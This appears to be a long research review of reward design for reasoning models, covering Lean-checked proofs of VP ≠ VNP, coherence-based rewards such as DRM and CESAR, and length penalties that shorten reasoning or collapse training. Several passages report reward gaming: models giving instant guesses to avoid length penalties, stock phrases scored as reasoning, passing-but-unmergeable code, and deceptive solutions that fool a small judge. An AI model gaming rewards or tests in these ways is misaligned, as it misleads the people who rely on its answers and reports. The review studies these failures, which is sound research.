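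Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. Training the 7B model to imitate the mixed format had already raised its score to 49.8, and the tiered reward added only 2.1 points. A second model, trained on the same problems without formal checks, reached 37.0. The gap between the two overstates the value of logical checking, because the second model couldn't run code and imitation training had made it worse than the base model on one of the mathematics benchmarks.

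### Certain but not yet understood

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP show how certain we can be that a theorem is true while understanding little about why. The theorem is about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have more terms, but the two quantities still differ only in that some of the determinant's terms have minus signs. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent by adding and multiplying, meaning that the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

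Anthropic released its proof of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI followed a few hours later. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. Lean certified the result before any mathematician had worked through the whole argument.

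The next day, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean versions of both proofs are stronger evidence of correctness than journals normally require. He could already see that the two proofs used similar techniques. But complexity theorists have shown that whole families of techniques can't settle questions of this kind, and he couldn't yet explain how the proofs get around one of these barriers.

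His colleague Lance Fortnow was in a similar position. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) outlines how Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases and handles each with a different method. He could not say what the proof means for Geometric Complexity Theory, a long-running research programme that had aimed at the same question by other means. Researchers want to know why an argument succeeded where earlier ones failed and what else it might prove, but a proof can be valid without making either clear.

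DeepSeek's marking scheme wouldn't have filled this gap. DeepSeek instructs the generator to write proofs that are "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow", but the scale deals almost entirely with errors and omissions. A proof also can't get full marks if it cites a published result without proving it. This rule blocks an easy way to cheat, but it favours long, self-contained proofs over the kind one specialist would write for another.

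### Proofs that experts struggle to read

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes her first impressions of OpenAI's proof. The proof has a Lean certificate, but she found it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out using that work. It also scattered the basic properties of one central construction across the paper, and OpenAI's Astra model had to collect them for her.

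Even a well-written proof can be hard to understand. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving an AI-written proof for a problem he had posed but failed to solve. He thought the proof was probably correct, and on the surface it was well written. But it gave little intuition and introduced a lot of new notation, so he decided it would be easier to prove the result himself than to work out the AI's argument.

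People write obscure proofs too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student he spent many hours on an early manuscript of a famous lemma and checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He understood the lemma only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. He also mentions another researcher's view that a badly written proof can teach more than a clear one, because readers have to work out the details themselves.

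These papers look much as one would expect from training that rewards only validity, but that doesn't establish the cause. A model can also often improve the exposition afterwards. Claude produced a more readable version of the Unique Games proof when Fortnow asked for one. Aaronson describes a third approach, in a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on a long-standing problem about networks. AI supplied the main ideas, and the three researchers then checked, simplified and clarified the argument. If rewriting is this easy, it may be better to train for validity first and work on clarity separately than to combine both in one reward. That works only if someone can tell whether the rewritten proof still makes the same argument.

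Programmers face a similar problem with code that passes its tests. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that research on how people understand programs can help mathematicians, since proofs and programs are closely related and Lean is a kind of programming language. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a test of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Common problems were missing tests and documentation, and poor code quality. In a March 2026 follow-up, project maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests of a popular benchmark, and would have rejected roughly half. The agents in both studies are now old, so the current rate may be quite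 different.

### Asking authors to show that they understand

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now judge understanding separately from the proof. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI, which has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares about it. The committee expects that such authors couldn't answer basic questions about their results.

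For STOC 2027, authors may submit at most five papers each, under their own names, and the organisers post every submission publicly. The *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose any substantial use. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, and STOC lists 1,665.

Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains why the problem matters, the intuition behind the proof and the main difficulties. AI may help with the slides, but an author has to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. Like the format tiers of Cao and colleagues, this rule can put a correct result below a weaker one, but its purpose is to check whether at least one person understands the work.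 The test is limited because a well-rehearsed author could give a good talk about a proof they only partly follow.

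## Rewarding coherence: scores that need no reference answer

DeepSeek trained its proof verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored. Most questions people ask a model have neither expert scores nor a reference answer. A coherence reward is attractive for these questions because a judge can apply it just by reading the reasoning. But researchers use "coherence" for at least three different properties, and a chain of thought can have all of them and still start from a false premise.

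### Step consistency, answer support and fluency

Instructions to AI judges differ in whether they cover step consistency, answer support or fluency. Steps are consistent if they follow from one another without contradiction, a final answer is supported if it follows from the reasoning, and text is fluent if it reads smoothly. The rubric in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) defines coherence as the absence of contradictions and abrupt jumps, and has a separate mark for whether the answer follows. Under the prompt in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), the judge mainly scores whether the text is readable and connected, and must not score factual accuracy.

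Suppose the question is how many days February had in 1900. The answer is 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

| Reasoning | Answer | Steps consistent? | Answer supported? | Fluent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. 1900 is divisible by 4, so February had an extra day." | 29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same | 28 | Yes | No | Yes |
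| "1900 century. 400 not divide. No leap, no extra day." | 28 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "1900 is divisible by 4, so it was a leap year. But century years must be divisible by 400, so it wasn't." | 28 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the chain with the wrong answer passes every test. Its first sentence is false, but nothing in the question or the later steps conflicts with it, so a judge has to know the calendar rule to catch the error. The last chain contradicts itself because the model corrects a mistake, and such corrections are usually worth encouraging. The rubric in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* allows for this by penalising self-corrections only when the model leaves them unresolved.

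Sometimes the question contains the false premise. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) generated such questions about photographs by replacing one true detail with a false one, and models often accepted the false detail and reasoned from it. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an answer reward and a judge's score for whether the reasoning was coherent, relevant and supported the answer. The model's overall score for recognising premises rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. They had also fine-tuned it on worked examples for this task, so the coherence score may have contributed little to the gain.

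### The Dimension-level Reward Model

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, built a reward from three scores, which they call the Dimension-level Reward Model (DRM):

- **Confidence** measures how probable the model found its own words. It is the average log-probability of the tokens in the reasoning plus the total log-probability of the tokens in the answer. Taking the average avoids penalising long, exploratory reasoning.
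- **Relevance** measures whether the reasoning addresses the question, stays close to any documents supplied with it and leads to the answer. A small model made for ranking texts supplies these scores.
- **Coherence** covers logical consistency, fluency and overall quality. The judge is a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, trained on human preferences.

DRM's coherence score therefore mixes step consistency with fluency, while answer support belongs to relevance. The team normalises each score within the group of responses to the same question and adds them up:

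reward = 0.1 × confidence + 0.2 × relevance + 0.7 × coherence.

They chose the weights by trying different combinations on a validation set. Scoring a response needs no reference answer, though choosing the weights presumably did.

In the first test, a model attempted each question several times, and the team kept the attempt with the highest score. The questions came from RewardBench 2, and for each one the model had to judge which response to a prompt was better. The table shows how often the kept attempt had the right answer.

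| Model | Random choice | Confidence | Relevance | Coherence | All three, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.17% | 65.44% | 72.32% | 78.55% | 78.57% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.46% | 63.10% | 66.76% | 76.35% | 76.16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.87% | 83.20% | 85.10% | 85.54% | 85.65% |

The coherence judge did about as well alone as the full mixture, and choosing by confidence was worse than choosing at random. It is hard to say how much of the judge's success comes from coherence. The judge is almost nine times the size of the models it scores, and it was trained on which responses people prefer, which is close to what these questions test, so it may often have picked the right answer without relying on coherence.

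### Training on the scores

The team first used DRM with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They sampled 20 responses to each question and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, whatever their answers. For comparison, they trained on pairs that matched a random correct response with a random incorrect one. They also tried DRM on wrong answers alone, so that both responses in every pair were incorrect. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

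| Benchmark | Before training | Answer-based pairs | DRM pairs | DRM pairs, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.6% | 43.4% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.7% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 50.4% | 52.6% | 57.5% | 55.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.3% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, with documents | 31.2% | 35.8% | 39.9% | 43.3% |

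DRM pairs gave better results than answer-based pairs on all 19 benchmarks for this model and for Qwen3-8B, and on 18 of 19 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The last column is the most interesting because its pairs contain two wrong responses, which an answer check can't tell apart. DRM's rankings of these responses still provided a useful training signal. That signal could be sounder logic, or a more thorough style that a 70B judge scores highly and an 8B model benefits from copying.

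Coherence alone worked less well for training than for selection. After training on coherence alone, Llama scored 45.8% on MATH-500, and its GPQA score had fallen to 29.8%.

The team also used DRM in GRPO, adding its advantage to the one from the answer check. With a weight of 0.7 on coherence, this can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, and one of the wrong ones scores much higher on coherence than the other three, which tie. Leaving out the two smaller scores, that wrong rollout gets −0.87 for its answer and 0.7 × 1.5 = +1.05 for coherence. Its total is +0.18, compared with +0.52 for each correct rollout.

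The combined reward beat the answer reward on 18 of 19 benchmarks for Llama and tied on the other. Results for the other two models were mixed, especially with DRM alone. Qwen3-8B scored 57.6% on GPQA with DRM and 43.9% with the answer reward. But on RM-Bench, which tests how well a model judges responses and closely resembles the training questions, it scored 72.8% with DRM and 85.6% with the answer reward. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 24.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA with documents after training on DRM alone, 29.2% with the combined reward and 36.5% with the answer reward.

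These GRPO runs don't test reference-free scoring, because Wang and colleagues attached the correct answer to the reasoning before giving it to the judge. The evidence that DRM can work without reference answers comes from the DPO experiments.

### CESAR: three rings, answer two

Good reasoning doesn't help if the model then gives a different answer. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, describe a case from Ke-Omni-R, an earlier model that answers questions about recordings. Asked how many times a telephone rings, it correctly wrote that the telephone rings three times, but then answered 2. Its training had rewarded only the right answer and the right format.

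Their own system, CESAR, starts from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and adds further rewards:

R = 5 × accuracy + format + consistency + keywords + brevity.

The team scaled each part to between 0 and 1. The last four can add at most 4, so a wrong answer can never outscore a right one.

The consistency reward measures how much the reasoning overlaps with the answer and with the question:

overlap = concepts in both texts ÷ concepts in the text that has more.

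The team counts shared words as shared concepts, which is a crude test of whether an answer follows from the reasoning. If the reasoning contains 20 different words and the answer is a single word, their overlap is at most 0.05, compared with 5 points for accuracy. In the telephone example, a plain word match would give "3" and "2" the same score, because the reasoning spells out "three". The keywords reward has a similar weakness, because it gives points for expressions such as "therefore" and "considering the options" whether or not a valid deduction follows.

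On MMAU Test-mini, a set of 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds, CESAR scored 77.1% and Ke-Omni-R scored 74.6%. The consistency reward accounts for 0.6 points of that difference, or six questions, and the keywords reward accounts for 1.0. The 0.6 figure is uncertain because the version without the consistency reward was Ke-Omni-R, which had trained on additional music data.

GPT-4o Audio, an OpenAI model, chose CESAR's reasoning over Ke-Omni-R's in about 64% of comparisons, with ties split equally. This suggests that the reasoning improved, but the orderly phrases that the keywords reward encouraged may also have raised CESAR's win rate.

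### More right answers, more contradictions

Accuracy can rise while consistency falls. In July 2026, Palandye and colleagues compared process and outcome rewards by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K's school word problems with

R = λ × process + (1 − λ) × outcome.

The process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, with a penalty for using more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. Unlike DRM, it needs a complete worked solution for every problem. The researchers called a chain valid if it had no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps.

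| Weight on process (λ) | Accuracy | Valid chains | Average deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | Not given | Not given |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | Not given | Not given |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |

Process-only training produced the most correct answers, but also the longest chains and the fewest valid chains. The paper's abstract describes these chains as more valid and closer to the reference length, which contradicts its own measurements. GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions within the chains, probably because each step earned credit separately and the reward didn't discourage steps from contradicting each other. Longer chains also have more room for contradictions.

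The accuracy figures come from 1,319 test questions, so a ten-point gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions. But each reward was tested with only one training run, and a second might have turned out differently. The validity figures are much weaker evidence because they cover only 45 questions. Process-only training produced valid chains for 10 of them and outcome-only training for 18, a difference that could be chance. Training with λ = 0.9 produced 27 valid chains, and the difference between that and process-only training is less likely to be chance.

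The model and the annotator also limit the result. A 0.5B model makes many mistakes that larger models don't, and it may respond differently to the same reward. The annotator, GPT-4o, is an old model that may mistake rambling for contradiction, and Palandye and colleagues caution that its labels may not match human judgement. The experiment supports the claim that a step reward can make a small model more accurate and less consistent, but it can't show how large the effect is or whether it occurs in the models people use now.

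### Correctness or plausibility?

Coherence scores mainly measure plausibility, which is often a useful clue to correctness. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts in mathematics education label each step of model-written solutions for relevance to the problem and coherence with earlier steps. Among GSM8K solutions with at least one invalid step, those that were relevant and coherent throughout reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the rest. The sample had only about 50 such solutions.

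A judge can also do well without checking a solution against the problem. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, used a 1.5B process reward model to choose among 16 solutions to each problem. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5% when the reward model saw the problem and 66.1% when it didn't, compared with 64.4% without any selection. The solution's internal coherence was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement. Scores changed much more when the researchers put random numbers into the problem than when they removed it, so the reward model detected some conflicts between problem and solution.

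*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) gives more direct evidence about false premises. An AI judge marked reasoning for coherence, faithfulness, utility and factuality, which here means staying grounded in the problem and inventing nothing. The first three marks were nearly interchangeable, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, but their correlations with factuality were only 0.35 to 0.61. A high coherence mark is therefore a much weaker guide to whether the reasoning starts from the right facts.

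Coherence may also become a weaker sign of correctness as models improve. Wang and colleagues repeated their selection test on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Choosing by coherence raised Llama's accuracy from 45.3% to 61.4%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 63.6% to 64.3%, although more than a third of its answers were wrong. Perhaps Qwen3-8B gave much the same answer every time, leaving little to choose between. Or its wrong answers may have been as coherent as its right ones, in which case rewarding coherence would do little to correct them.

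When answers can be checked, using a coherence score alongside the check is safer than using it as a replacement. *FACT-E* (2026) multiplies a score for the links between steps by a score for whether the reasoning chain solves the task, so coherent reasoning that fails the task scores low.

Without an answer check, comparing several solutions may reveal more than judging one. In preliminary experiments, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) used a 0.6B model to evaluate honest and deceptive solutions from GPT-5. The deceptive solutions fooled the small model when it judged them in the ordinary way, but the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how well the solutions fitted together. This measure could expose a false premise that appears in only some solutions, but it wouldn't help with February 1900 if every solution treated all years divisible by 4 as leap years.

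## Length penalties: paying for shorter reasoning

A reasoning model can be correct and coherent and still write far more than the question needs, which adds expense and delay. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden et al., 2025) cites a finding that R1 and QwQ-32B write over 10,000 tokens when asked "What is 2 + 3?", mostly by retracing their first steps.

An answer-only reward does not discourage long reasoning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that it gives the same reward to a correct answer after 50 tokens as to one after 2,000. Within a group, the two solutions get the same advantage, so training reinforces them equally. A length penalty gives the shorter solution a higher reward, and therefore a larger advantage.

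### Paying only for correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, pay nothing for a wrong answer and slightly more for a short correct answer than for a long one:

reward = correct × (1 − α × S((length − mean) ÷ standard deviation)).

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty's strength. The mean and standard deviation describe the lengths of the correct responses to the same question. S is the sigmoid function, S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

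Suppose the correct solutions to the jacket problem average 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 100, and α is 0.2. A correct solution of 100 tokens is one standard deviation below the mean. S(−1) is 0.27, so its reward is 1 − 0.2 × 0.27 ≈ 0.95. A correct solution of 300 tokens gets a reward of 0.85, and no correct solution gets less than 0.8, however long it is. Because the formula compares solutions to the same question, it doesn't penalise a long derivation just because the problem is hard.

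Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 3,200 problems for 100 steps. With α at 0.1, its average response on MATH-500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by about 1%. With α at 0.2, responses on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%. The penalty caused only part of this reduction, since responses also got shorter with α at 0. Compared with that run, an α of 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on GSM8K's school problems and 22% on AIME, so the reduction was larger on easier problems. With α at 0.4, responses shortened so quickly that accuracy fell more.

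The method also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that every rollout in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest solution's reward is then α ÷ 2 above the mean, and the standard deviation is α ÷ √12. Dividing the first by the second gives √3, or about 1.73, whatever α is. With the division, an α of 0.01 would therefore produce updates as large as an α of 0.4, much as tiny differences in R1's language score could produce full-sized updates. When Arora and Zanette restored the division, length and accuracy both dropped sharply.

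### Token budgets and difficulty

Another approach lets the user choose the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1000 tokens" to each question and trained a 1.5B model with

reward = correct − 0.0003 × |budget − length|.

A correct answer that misses the budget by 500 tokens gets a reward of 0.85. If it misses by more than about 3,300 tokens, it gets a lower reward than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. After training, the model's average lengths were within about 3% of the request on mathematics, but 20% to 40% off on other kinds of question. Its accuracy was about one percentage point below that of the same model trained without budgets. A second version, which treats the budget as a maximum and rewards only correct answers, removed that difference in accuracy. The user still has to guess how much reasoning a problem needs.

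Xiang and colleagues estimate this from the rollouts themselves. Their Adaptive Length Penalty charges more per token on problems that the model usually solves:

reward = correct − β × length × max(solve rate, 1 ÷ K).

K is the number of rollouts for the problem, and β sets the overall strength of the penalty. With 16 rollouts, the penalty per token is 16 times as large on a problem that every rollout solves as on one that a single rollout solves. Training DeepScaleR-1.5B this way roughly halved its token use with little loss of accuracy. The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest problems as on the easiest, compared with 2.41 times for the original. The ratio was 4.57 for a model trained with Arora and Zanette's reward, so a penalty can produce much of this adaptation without measuring difficulty.

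The adaptive formula also penalizes wrong answers for their length. This penalty is very small on hard problems, but if every rollout fails, length is the only thing that distinguishes their rewards. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in this case cancels both β and 1 ÷ K, so the shortest failure gets a full-sized positive advantage.

### Why length should not count for wrong answers

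Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and we subtract a penalty proportional to the length of the reasoning, reaching 0.5 at the maximum length allowed. The table shows a model's average reward when the penalty applies to every answer and when it applies only to correct ones.

| Behaviour | Chance of being right | Length counts for every answer | Length counts only for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
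| Full-length reasoning | 10% | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.40 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Instant guess, open question | About 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Instant guess, four options | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If length counts for every answer, the model scores higher on the open question by giving up. Full-length reasoning has to succeed more than half the time to beat an instant wrong guess, so the penalty discourages effort on the problems the model is still learning to solve. If length counts only for correct answers, the model scores higher by trying. But on the four-option question in the last row, full-length reasoning must succeed more than half the time to beat guessing, even under the correct-only rule.

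*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared giving a length reward only to correct answers with giving it to all answers, and found that the correct-only rule led to higher accuracy and shorter responses. When wrong answers also earned the reward, a short wrong answer could score about as well as a long correct one, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers. *GDPO*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues, also tests a length reward that depends on correctness.

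The same problem arises outside mathematics. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model that predicts search queries. According to the report, the model's chain of thought can be short because the user's intent was obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input. A plain length penalty rewards both equally. When training kept penalizing length regardless of quality, the model stopped reasoning before it had learned to keep its queries relevant without reasoning.

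*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) is a practical exception. Its reward penalises overlong wrong answers in full and reduces the penalty for correct answers to hard problems. But the penalty begins only near the maximum length. A wrong answer of moderate length is penalised no more than an instant guess, so the model has little incentive to give up early.

### The collapse experiments

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues reported what happens when such training runs for longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with 11 different rewards and kept everything else the same, including the set of about 15,000 mathematics problems, the 16 rollouts per question and the 1,200 training steps. In the central comparison, they gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity and varied the weight on the length of wrong answers. Another reward deducted up to 0.3 from every answer for its length. Before training, the model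 scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens.

| Reward | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| Correct answers only, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| Weight of 0.01 on wrong answers | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| Weight of 0.10 on wrong answers | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |
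| Same charge for every answer | 86.8%, 3,279 | Not given | 68.0%, 561 |

Every run with a weight on wrong answers looked successful at step 400, using far fewer tokens with almost the same accuracy. By step 1,200, all of them had lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy.

Lee and colleagues blame the groups in which every rollout is wrong. Suppose four wrong answers use 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens, and the reward subtracts a penalty proportional to length. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the shortest answer has an advantage of +1.16 and the longest −1.16, whatever the size of the penalty. Being 30 tokens shorter therefore moves the policy more than being right does in a group where half the answers are right. Because of the division, these advantages stay at an ordinary size however small the differences in length become, rather than growing without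 limit as the researchers describe. All 16 rollouts fail about 3% of the time on a problem with a 20% solve rate, and about 19% of the time on one with a 10% solve rate.

The experiment is weaker evidence against penalising wrong answers for length than the table suggests, and the instant-guess calculation is a better reason not to penalise them. As printed, the formulas for the weighted runs reward *longer* wrong answers slightly more, but the explanation for why those runs collapsed assumes the opposite. Either the formulas contain a sign error or something else caused the collapses. The reward that penalised length in every answer also led to a collapse, but it was tested in only one run. One of the two runs that penalised only correct answers collapsed too. If such runs fail half the time anyway, three failures in a row would happen by chance one time in eight.

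Penalising every answer can also fail in the other direction. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3-4B with

reward = correct − length ÷ maximum length,

under which a correct answer of maximum length earns 0, the same as an instant wrong guess. The responses got shorter at first and stayed accurate. Later the average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers were growing longer. The researchers suspect that the pressure had damaged the model's ability to finish a valid solution, leaving it to produce incoherent text.

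### When correct-only rewards become unstable

The second correct-only run in the table differed from the first only in its random starting point. Lee and colleagues think it collapsed because of groups in which every answer was correct. In such a group, length is again the only difference between the 16 rollouts, and the division turns small differences into large advantages. If the correct answers happen to become short early in training, the policy can keep shortening them until it can no longer solve the problems.

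The first run may only have been slower. Its responses were still shrinking when training stopped, and its accuracy had fallen by 3.4 points in the last 200 steps.

*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a model called Metis-1.6, shows that a length penalty applied only to correct answers can lead training to discourage some of them. In its reward, a correct answer earns 1 if it is no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if it is longer, while a wrong answer earns 0. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, six of them short and six long. The mean reward is 0.56, so the long correct answers score below the mean and training makes them less likely. This happens whenever more than two-thirds of the group is correct. The better the model gets at a type of problem, the more training discourages its full derivations. To fix this, the report removes the negative signal from long correct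 answers and keeps the positive signal for short ones.

ACOER, a method from Lee and colleagues, instead adjusts the strength of the penalty during training. It starts with a small bonus for short correct answers, raises it by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and cuts it by 5% at a time if accuracy drops by more than two percentage points. It also measures length against a moving average of recent correct answers rather than a fixed maximum. After training, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 and used 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before. But two runs with the same simple reward ended 25 points apart, so one good run is limited evidence that ACOER is stable.

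He and colleagues split each group of rollouts into a shorter and a longer half and compare their accuracy. For each question, the reward favours the length of the more accurate half. When the rollouts are all right or all wrong, the halves tie and length has no effect on the reward, so neither of these troublesome kinds of group changes the policy. After training, Qwen3-4B used 37% fewer tokens than before.

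### Learning to judge before learning to solve

Reasoning can also become shorter when the reward doesn't depend on length. In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in two stages. In the first, the model read a problem and a finished solution and judged whether the answer was correct, earning a reward of 1 for the right verdict. The training set contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem, so the model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. In the second stage, the model solved problems with an ordinary reward for correct answers. The team compared this with spending all 250 training steps on solving problems, and with two variants.

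| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 76.1%, 23,400 tokens | 73.7%, 9,800 tokens |
| Judging only | 75.9%, 22,400 | 77.8%, 8,500 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8%, 14,800 | 78.1%, 9,100 |
| Judging and solving mixed, then solving | 79.7%, 16,400 | 75.0%, 12,400 |

Training on judging and then on solving gave the best accuracy in both columns and cut the average length in mathematics by 37%. The order of training had little effect on accuracy in mathematics but mattered in the other subjects. Solutions on MATH-500 shrank from 6,800 tokens to 2,000, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.2%. Responses to logic puzzles and instruction-following tests, however, became longer and more accurate.

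One example asks for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). The model trained only on solving finds the answer, (3, π/2), then goes on to check it, consider the opposite angle and negative radii, and discuss degrees. The model that was first trained to judge reaches the same answer in a few sentences.

Duo and colleagues suggest that a model that can recognise a bad line of reasoning abandons it before writing it out. Words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer during the second stage, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The judging prompt also told the model to analyse the answer "concisely", so the model may have picked up a terser style that the second stage then reinforced. The experiments used only one base model, and judging alone barely shortened its mathematical reasoning.

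### When reasoning disappears by itself

Shorter reasoning is not always a sign of efficiency. In February 2026, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, studied a reward for tasks where no program can check the answer. It measures how probable the model finds a reference answer after its own reasoning:

reward = log(probability of the reference answer, given the question and the reasoning).

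If one chain of thought gives the reference answer a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1, their rewards are −0.7 and −2.3. The reward contains no length term and works even when the reference is a full page of text.

On mathematics problems with short answers, two 3B models, Llama and Qwen, wrote shorter chains of thought at first, but the length then recovered. On long-form tasks they almost stopped reasoning. Llama's average chain of thought fell from 474 tokens to 9 on proofs and from 134 to 14 on general instructions, while Qwen's fell from 226 to 5 and from 84 to 17. About five of the remaining tokens were formatting. The trained models predicted the reference answers about as well as models fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, so the method was in effect imitating those answers while using more compute than fine-tuning.

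The researchers traced the start of the decline to the original models, which tended to assign the reference answer a lower probability after a longer chain. Reinforcement learning strengthened that tendency. They then tried penalising very short chains and, separately, keeping the policy closer to the original model. Both kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. The decline resembles the one in Yu and colleagues' runs, where reasoning dwindled on tasks that the model could do without it.

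It is less clear why the reasoning failed to become useful. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a long answer may give the model enough room to work things out internally as it writes. Longer training might help, since a similar reward eventually beat plain imitation on long answers in an earlier study that used roughly ten times as much training.

### What brevity costs on hard problems

Average scores can hide the accuracy lost to shorter reasoning, because most benchmarks contain many problems that a model can still solve with fewer tokens. On the easiest of MATH-500's five levels, ACOER cut token use by 79% and accuracy stayed at 97.7%. On the hardest level, it cut token use by 53% and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

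The first correct-only run shows a much larger loss. Its MATH-500 score fell by only 4.4 points, which a designer who checked only that benchmark would have considered a reasonable trade for shorter reasoning. But its score on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, and it solved three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, down from nine.

More reasoning doesn't always help. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of three small models with different length penalties and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with a penalty that brought its responses to about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% with no penalty and over 12,000 tokens. As responses grew longer, the most common answer across many attempts kept getting more accurate,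 but individual attempts differed from it more often. The best length therefore depends on whether the user takes a single answer or the most common of many.

The effect of length also depends on a problem's difficulty. He and colleagues sorted problems by how often Qwen3 models solved them before any length training. Length made the most difference on problems the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where attempts much shorter or longer than the average correct solution did worse. On harder problems, longer attempts succeeded barely more often than short ones. The models hadn't yet been trained on length, so this result doesn't rule out that training could teach them to use the extra length.

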